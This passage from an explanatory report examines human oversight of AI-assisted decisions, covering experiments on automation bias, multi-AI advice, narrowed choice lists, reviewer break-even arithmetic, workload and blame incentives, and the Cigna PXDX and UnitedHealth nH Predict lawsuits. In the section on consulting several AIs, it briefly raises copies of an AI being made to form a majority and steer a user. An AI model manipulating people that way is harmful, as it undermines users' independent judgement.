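A manager also has to think of the option, and the worker is more likely to know that a later shift would solve the problem. Ji objects that writing about human oversight focuses on the official who uses the system and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can question and reshape it. Inviting the worker to propose an option before the manager sees the cards would partly answer that objection and cost the firm very little.

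### Where the summary appears

Even when the manager can see every option, what she reads first may shape her view of them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with AI summaries of customer reviews on Amazon. Their 278 participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read the seller's description, and then half saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, while the other half saw the reviews first. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each stage.

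The summary moved people's attitudes towards it by 0.64 points on average, but the size of the effect depended on its position and tone. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply these average shifts for someone whose previous rating was typical:

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

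The difference between the effects of negative and positive summaries may be partly due to people's initial opinions. If most of them liked a product after reading the seller's description, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

The customer reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when they conflicted with the AI summary, people moved further towards the reviews. However, participants often failed to notice what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28%.

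The one-line reason on the manager's card resembles a negative summary shown before the evidence. The experiment suggests showing her the attendance log first, or at least making sure she reads it, since it could still correct a first impression. But on a real shopping site or in a busy personnel department, many people will read only the summary. The participants had nothing at stake, though, and the researchers had rewritten the summaries to be more one-sided than Amazon's usually are. A manager who knows the worker may be harder to sway.

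### Asking several AIs

People might consult several AI systems to escape the bias of any one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants judged 50 cases each, answering once before seeing any advice and again afterwards. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases, while the participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

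In two of the tasks, final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. Three AIs made no significant difference for reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

Agreement among the AIs mattered more than their number. When three AIs unanimously contradicted a participant's first answer about income, the participant switched in 84% of cases, compared with 44% when the AIs were split two to one. Switching to the unanimous answer was often sensible, because unanimous panels tended to be right. But when a unanimous panel was wrong and the participant had been right, the participant kept the correct answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the panel was split.

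When one of five AIs disagreed with the others, people were less likely to follow the majority in the reoffending and dating tasks. Accuracy still improved after a four-to-one split, but after a three-to-two split it didn't improve in any task, and people became significantly less confident in two. A second experiment, with 88 new participants, gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational style, which made no significant difference to accuracy.

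These tasks had only two possible answers, so another AI could support one of them but not add another. A firm that bought three personnel systems might get three lists, one of which included the later shift. But if all three systems learned from the firm's past cases and used its letter templates, they would probably omit the same things, and their agreement would make the manager more confident in an incomplete list. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that AIs are easy to copy, so someone could create enough copies to form a majority and steer the user.

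### When a shorter list helps

Removing options can also improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring healthy tiles. The final score was the number of healthy tiles left.

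An AI that had learned the game limited which tiles a player could choose. It gave every burning tile a score *q*, scaled so that the best was 1 and the worst was 0, and kept each tile whose score was within a margin ε of the best:

*q*(tile) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0, only the AI's top-ranked tile remained, so the player in effect carried out the AI's decision, while with ε = 1 every burning tile remained and the player chose without the AI's help. The system also gave all tiles except the best a small random boost, so a slight change in ε changed average results only slightly. This made it easier to search for the best value of ε.

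The best results came with ε around 0.1, which gave players a fairly short list. Players then did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI. The measure counted burned tiles as losses, so players presumably lost about 30% fewer tiles than people alone. The improvement over the AI is more surprising, because the AI was much better at the game than unaided people. A likely explanation is that the AI ruled out the players' worst mistakes, while the players sometimes chose better than the AI among the remaining tiles. Players could not override the restriction, and they didn't have to work out when to trust the AI.

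With the best value of ε, the method cannot do worse on average than the AI alone or the person alone, because the possible values include both of those extremes. But finding that value requires playing the game many times with different values and comparing the scores.

In the lateness case, suppose the software scores dismissal at 1, a final warning at 0.95, a later shift at 0.6 and no action at 0. Leaving aside the random boost, ε = 0.1 keeps dismissal and the final warning, and the later shift appears only once ε reaches 0.4. The firm has no equivalent of healthy tiles for judging which value of ε is better. It could count subsequent absences or resignations, but managers, workers and unions would disagree about how much each should matter, and about whether a dismissal was fair even if attendance improved. If the software's scores measure similarity to past decisions, choosing ε to match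 those decisions would only reproduce them.

Straitouri and colleagues call the game a "toy" and acknowledge that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness. In the game, losing a few more tiles in one round can be worth it if the average improves. But if a firm dismisses a worker because the list left out her best option, better average results do not help her, and she may have a claim to an explanation.

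The game also complicates the case for a write-in box. Players did better because they could not choose most of the tiles, and letting them pick any tile might have brought back many of the mistakes the AI had prevented. A firm could run a similar test on the choice of which colleague to call in when someone is late, by counting the hours that nobody covered. If a fixed short list left fewer hours uncovered, the firm would have a good reason to omit the write-in box for that choice. It has no comparable evidence for omitting one when the manager chooses a sanction.

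## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Even if the manager's list includes every reasonable option, the software may put the wrong one first. Suppose it recommends dismissing a worker for five late arrivals, but the site log shows that on two of those mornings the manager had sent the worker to another site. If the manager approves the dismissal anyway, she makes an error of commission, which means following a wrong output despite evidence against it.

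A reviewer makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Suppose the software normally warns managers when a worker is on protected leave, but this time it doesn't. A manager who relies on the warning won't open the leave record, so she misses the problem. Automation bias covers both this error and accepting a wrong recommendation. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct recommendation, which can do as much damage.

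### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help, which Aviation Today (2000) called the first direct comparison of this kind. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, and told everyone that the gauges were always right.

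*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the fuller results. Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map for another six.

| Events | Average with the aid | Average without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
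| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. Overrating the aid does not explain these errors, since on average the students guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

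The paper's abstract reports that the unaided students did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, the aid added about five correct responses. Whether that makes the aid better overall depends on which events people miss, since five extra button presses on a map wouldn't make up for missing one engine fire.

Pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who were working for course credit and had little reason to be careful. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, and afterwards they said that the message alone would not have justified doing so.

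### How the errors arise

Omission errors happen because people stop scanning the gauges when something else seems to be doing it. Commission errors can happen when a person never looks at the contrary evidence, or looks at it but gives the machine's output more weight. Putting the site log on the first screen might help a manager who never opens it, but it wouldn't help one who read the log and trusted the software more.

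Aviation Today reports several reasons that Skitka and colleagues gave for both errors. People prefer to make the least mental effort. They work less hard in a group and may treat a computer as a group member, which also lets them feel less responsible. They may defer to it as an authority. Self-doubt is another possibility, because a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he, rather than the computer, has missed something. A manager who first opens a file when the recommendation arrives is in much the same position.

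Language models can make errors harder to spot. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to the models' fluent, confident wording and to outputs that are only partly correct. It mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. In the lateness case, a generated reason might contain five correct dates followed by a false inference that the worker had ignored an earlier warning. A manager who checks the dates could easily believe that she has checked the whole reason.

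Reliance also seems to grow with use. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments and report that over-reliance (accepting advice that is wrong) increased as people repeatedly used an AI that recommended decisions. Tiredness might explain this in a long session, but it also happened with short sessions spread over a longer period. In two further studies, people often relied on the AI appropriately for easy decisions but over-relied on it much more for difficult ones. This is a problem for human review because difficult cases are usually the reason for having a reviewer.

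Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a related result from his own research. Systems that simply gave people an answer were associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Neither summary gives effect sizes, so it is hard to say how fast vigilance declines. Still, both suggest that a firm shouldn't assume managers who catch errors in their first week with the software will still catch them a year later.

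### Clinicians, tutors and lay people

A system can mislead specialists and still make them more accurate overall, so counting only the mistakes it causes can make it look harmful. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI assistance. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two per 100 scans, to automation bias.

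*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. Participants read tutors' remarks to a student who had just solved a maths problem and judged whether each was effective praise. The correct answers came from two senior tutors and a learning scientist. Participants did 20 items without AI and 20 with each of four AI displays. The AI was right 80% of the time. The table compares the unaided items with those where the display showed only the AI's answer.

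| Share of items that participants got wrong | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer wrong, but not shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI's answer wrong, and shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI's answer right, but not shown | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's answer right, and shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The items the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Without advice, more than half of their answers were wrong, as the first row shows. A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation might therefore have made the same mistake without it. Wrong advice raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people.

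The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong advice than lay people did, but also more of its good advice. The AI alone made four errors in a set of 20 items, so accepting every answer would have produced fewer errors than either group made. Tutors corrected about 1.4 of the AI's errors but introduced 3.3 new ones, ending with 5.9. Lay people ended with about 5.2, because they mostly followed the AI's suggestions.

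The tutors were on average 22 years old and, without AI, were no more accurate than the lay people. They were more sceptical but not more skilled, so this result does not show that expertise is a handicap. The study was also designed so that the AI was right on the first five items, which may have encouraged people to trust it. Adding a written explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, but did not significantly change their accuracy.

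### Recruiters and lenders who mostly went their own way

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 Italians and Germans acted as applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and playing a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

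About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which system they had, and warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

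The professionals did not follow either AI closely. When an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe an automation bias.

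The advice still changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. Italian applicants also did worse under the generic AI. Reviewers can thus reject a system's preferred candidate nearly half the time and still pass on its bias, because a modest influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices.

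EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although the professionals often didn't follow the system's recommendations. The generic hiring model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at 91% against 85%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. A recruiter who overrode the generic model to avoid discriminating would on average have chosen candidates who were slower at addition. Whether that is an error depends on whether her job is to improve performance or to protect applicants' rights. Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and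 they wanted better guidance on when to override the system.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

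The second result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
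| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. On this hypothesis, people who are worse than the AI can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, so their changes tend to do harm. This fits the tutors well.

The results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as the manager does with her three cards. When people wrote or designed something, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

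Most of the AI in those experiments predated today's generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Its margin of error is too wide to show that human-AI combinations have become worse since 2024.

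The newer analysis differs on some details. It linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, and it found that human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for further experiments. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. Even so, the analysis found the same overall pattern as the earlier one in an almost entirely different set of studies.

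For a firm deciding whether to give its managers software, the first comparison suggests that the software will probably help them. For a firm that already has the software and is deciding whether to add a manager to reduce errors, the second comparison gives little reason to expect an improvement where the software performs better than the manager. Huq's worry that a human reviewer may make an accurate system worse therefore has considerable experimental support. The averages don't show whether a particular firm's software performs better than its managers, and they don't cover other reasons for having a reviewer, such as hearing the worker's explanation.

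### Judges who override risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial sees a risk score or a recommendation based on one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites three studies that report that judges often override this advice, including one by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on 62 judges.

Some of these judges did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made good use of information about the case that it did not have. The judges who did worse also used extra information, but they chose it badly. They were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct before trial. *Man and machine* treats the explanation as suggestive because the sample of judges is small.

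If a judge overrides the software's recommendation and jails someone because of their address, her review would look real under the European guidelines on automated decisions, even though it would be worse than no review. She has full authority, has considered a factor beyond the recommendation, and has changed the outcome.

Harmful overrides can follow a pattern. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that after Kentucky introduced a risk assessment as part of a bail reform, judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, while the total number of releases did not increase. In Virginia, by contrast, a sentencing tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it, but they prevented some of that harm by systematically departing from the tool.

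Some mistaken overrides are also easier to detect than others. If a judge releases someone against the software's advice and the person fails to appear, the mistake is visible, but if she jails someone the software advised releasing, no one can observe whether that person would have appeared. In the lateness case, too, a manager can learn whether the worker will be late again only by keeping her.

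### When a reviewer adds errors

If software makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% are wrong, it makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 100. If she also wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, she adds 490 errors. The firm ends up with 590 errors instead of the 200 it would have had without her.

To break even, she could wrongly override no more than 100 of the 9,800 sound recommendations, or about 1%. In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that she overrides. The share of cases that end wrongly is then

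*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

and review reduces errors only if *f* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). The limit becomes much stricter as the software improves. Here it is for a reviewer who always catches half of the errors:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught per 10,000 | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 500 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 0.25% |

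In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and tutors caught 34% of its errors. At that rate, they would remove more errors than they added only if they rejected fewer than 8.5% of its correct answers, but they rejected 20.6%. In contrast, the Michigan software's fraud accusations were wrong so often that even cancelling them at random would have removed far more errors than it added.

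This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. A reviewer who only makes outcomes milder can be worth having even if most of her overrides are wrong. In the first example, the reviewer makes 4.9 wrong overrides for every error she catches. If every error she catches is an unjustified dismissal and every wrong override results in a warning that was too mild, the firm is still better off with her as long as an unjustified dismissal is more than 4.9 times as bad as an overly mild warning.

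The calculation also assumes that catching an error fixes it. With three cards, the manager may correctly reject dismissal but then pick a final warning for a worker who should have faced no action.

### Reading an override rate

The reviewer in the first example overrides 590 recommendations, a rate of 5.9%. Someone who looked only at that figure might take it as a sign of healthy independence, but just 100 of the 590 overrides were right. Compare her with three other reviewers who see the same 10,000 recommendations:

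| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 200 |
| Overrides exactly the 200 wrong ones | 2% | 0 |
| Overrides 200 at random | 2% | About 392 |
| Catches half the errors and overrides 5% of the sound ones | 5.9% | 590 |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, although one makes no mistakes and the other isn't reading the files. The first may be rubber-stamping, but she leaves fewer errors than the third or fourth. If the software were wrong in only 2 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override 0.2% of its recommendations, a rate very close to that of someone who approved everything.

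The software doesn't record errors of omission as overrides either. When the leave warning fails to appear and the manager approves the dismissal, it records an ordinary approval.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the general point that agreement with an AI does not show whether people can tell its good advice from its bad. They call the ability to make that distinction and act on it "appropriate reliance". They found 22 studies that measured it. Twenty tested novices and only two tested people with experience of the field or of AI, so good evidence about experienced reviewers is scarce.

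To interpret an override rate, a firm would first need a check, independent of the reviewers, of how often the software is wrong. It could then work out how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations, how often they reject sound ones, and whether the decisions they substitute are any better. It would also help to know what reviewers would have decided without seeing the software's recommendation, because those who agree with it may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

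Appeals can't supply these figures, because they mostly reveal overly harsh decisions against people who complain. A random sample that includes approved cases is better, but errors are rare. Software that is wrong 2% of the time makes about ten errors in 500 files. If the managers caught five of those ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. This uncertainty is the main argument for adding seeded cases, in which the firm already knows what is wrong. Seeded cases work best for errors of fact, such as a broken clock or an overlooked period of leave, and can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether five late mornings deserve dismissal.

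After SCHUFA, a firm whose managers almost always accept the top-ranked option has a legal reason to want more overrides on record. It could get them by telling each manager to reject one recommendation in twenty. If the managers had no better information than before, their choices would be little better than random. If the software were wrong 2% of the time, random rejections would correct about 10 errors in 10,000 cases and introduce about 490 new ones.

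## How workload and incentives reduce review to a signature

However skilled a manager is, she can't catch the software's errors in files she doesn't open. Whether she opens a file depends largely on how many her employer gives her and on what happens to her when she disagrees with the software. Even careful, trained reviewers with full authority can end up signing off with little review if their employer gives them too many files or penalizes them for disagreeing.

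### Minutes per file

Suppose a personnel bureau handles lateness files for many employers, and each of its managers receives 300 a day. A working day of 450 minutes leaves 1.5 minutes per file. If a manager needs 12 minutes to check a file properly by opening the attendance and site logs and perhaps telephoning the worker, she can check at most 37 files a day, or about one in eight, even if signing the others takes no time.

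If 30 of the 300 recommendations are wrong and she catches half the errors in the files she checks, she will correct about two and sign the other 28. She is as careful as before, but her catch rate has fallen from 50% to about 6%. The bureau would need eight managers to check everything. If half the errors were in the riskiest eighth of the files and she checked those files, she would correct seven or eight. But she would need some way to identify them, and the obvious guide is the software's own confidence score.

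Repetition is another problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another from an AI agent stop paying close attention. Giving reviewers more time per file might not prevent this.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A manager with enough time may still have little reason to use it. If she considers only her own interests, a check is worthwhile when

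*p* × *c* × *B* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* the chance that she catches the error, *B* the benefit to her of a catch and *k* the cost of checking. Suppose she catches half of the errors, and a catch is worth 60 minutes to her, meaning that she would give up an hour of her time to have found one.

| Recommendations that are wrong | What a check is worth to her | What a catch would have to be worth to justify 12 minutes |
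|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10% | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1% | 0.3 minutes | 40 hours |

A 12-minute check is not worth the manager's time at any of these error rates. Conscience and professional pride can raise *B*, and many people check for those reasons. But a wrongly dismissed worker might value catching the same error at several months' wages, and the manager gets none of that value unless the bureau arranges it.

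The table also implies that better software can leave more errors than before, if it improves enough to discourage checking but not enough to make up for the lost checks. Suppose a quicker check takes 2.5 minutes and still catches half of the errors. At a 10% error rate it is worth 3 minutes, so the manager checks, and 5% of cases end wrongly (ignoring any good recommendations she rejects). If the supplier then reduces the error rate to 6%, a check is worth only 1.8 minutes, so she stops, and 6% of cases end wrongly. If the supplier had reduced the error rate to 1%, fewer cases would have ended wrongly than before, even with nobody checking.

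### Blame for overriding

A reviewer also has to consider what happens if she rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid and sees a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the tool's output may lead to unnecessary care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right.

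Let *A* be the blame a manager expects for approving a wrong recommendation and *O* the blame she expects for overriding a correct one. If she cares only about blame, she should override only when she thinks the chance that the software is wrong exceeds *O*/(*A* + *O*). With equal blame, this threshold is 50%. If she expects four times as much blame for a mistaken override as for a mistaken approval, it is 80%, and she will sign a dismissal she is 70% sure is wrong, even after reading the whole file. More time would help only if it made her surer that the dismissal is wrong.

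An approver can say that she followed the system, whereas someone who overrides it can cite only her own judgement. The resulting imbalance in blame probably varies in practice, and after a scandal over wrongful dismissals, approving may become the riskier choice.

### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) modelled a more general version of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. A superior may have the right to choose a project but know less about the possible projects than her subordinate does. If their interests overlap enough, she does best to accept his proposal. He then has real authority, although she could overrule him.

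The superior can put effort into informing herself. In the model, she gets a benefit *B* if she learns enough to choose her best project. If she doesn't, she still gets *B* when the subordinate is informed (probability *e*) and his favourite project is also hers (probability *α*). The gain from becoming informed is therefore

*B*(1 − *αe*)

and she keeps making an effort until a little more would cost more than it adds. If accepting proposals unread serves her well 90% of the time, informing herself is worth a tenth of *B*. At 99%, it is worth a hundredth. She loses real authority because the proposals are good, without anyone changing her job description.

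Aghion and Tirole also saw an advantage in busy superiors. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to prepare good proposals, so an overloaded superior may get more initiative from her staff. The lateness software offers no such advantage, because it drafts the same options whether or not anyone overrules it. Real authority over the lateness files lies with the people who set the weights and filters, and with whoever decided on 300 files a day. The manager is also worse placed than the superior in the model, who chooses her own effort and benefits from the result.

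### Cigna's PXDX process

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, refused claims for certain tests and treatments. Software flagged claims that didn't match PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis), Cigna's list of the procedures it accepted for each illness, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. The software was much simpler than current AI, but the doctors' position was similar to that of people who review AI output.

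According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 12 minutes each, they would have taken 60,000 hours, enough to occupy about 185 doctors full time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared, and ProPublica mentions no equivalent score for accuracy.

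The company also had a financial incentive to avoid full reviews. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It estimated in a presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If the executives' figure is right, ordinary reviews would have cost more than the refusals saved, so the policy made financial sense only if nobody opened the files.

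Cigna also expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal. When a reviewer catches a wrongful refusal, the insurer has to pay a claim that the patient would probably never have pursued. *B* can therefore be negative for the insurer in cash terms, although lawsuits and lost customers may outweigh this.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

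Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the process existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous. But Alan Muney, who led the creation of the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

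Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Courthouse News reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let some of them continue with claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests). He ruled that they had adequately alleged that treating a refusal as a medical director's decision was an abuse of discretion when the director merely "pushes the button". At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he made no finding about what Cigna did. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PXDX is an algorithm.

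An April *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. In August, the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into rehabilitation. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others allege that the insurer let the tool replace its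 doctors' judgement.

The same newsletter reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that made the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. An average over many patients would leave more room for individual exceptions, but each exception would still count against the target. If the account is accurate, staff risked discipline for departing from the software's prediction even when they were right.

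The lawsuit also popularized a claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 refusals could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high.

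UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that nH Predict is a care-support tool for planning recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that these depend on whether the insurer kept the promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017, including performance reviews and pay records for its medical directors and care coordinators. She refused the plaintiffs'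 demand for the source code. The pay records may be more useful to them than the code, because they could show whether employees earned more by agreeing with the tool.

The judge relied partly on a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding does not establish that nH Predict caused the increase, because the insurer brought in a new company at the same time. The judge used the finding only to decide which documents were relevant.

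In September 2026 UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied liability and noted that the court had not certified a class. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others, so these dates may slip.

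### Symbolic reassurance

*Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, argues that human oversight of AI in health care works more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection. One reason it gives is that clinicians lack the time and institutional support to question what the software produces. Its other reasons are that AI can amplify existing inequities on a huge scale and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer may not notice harm to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

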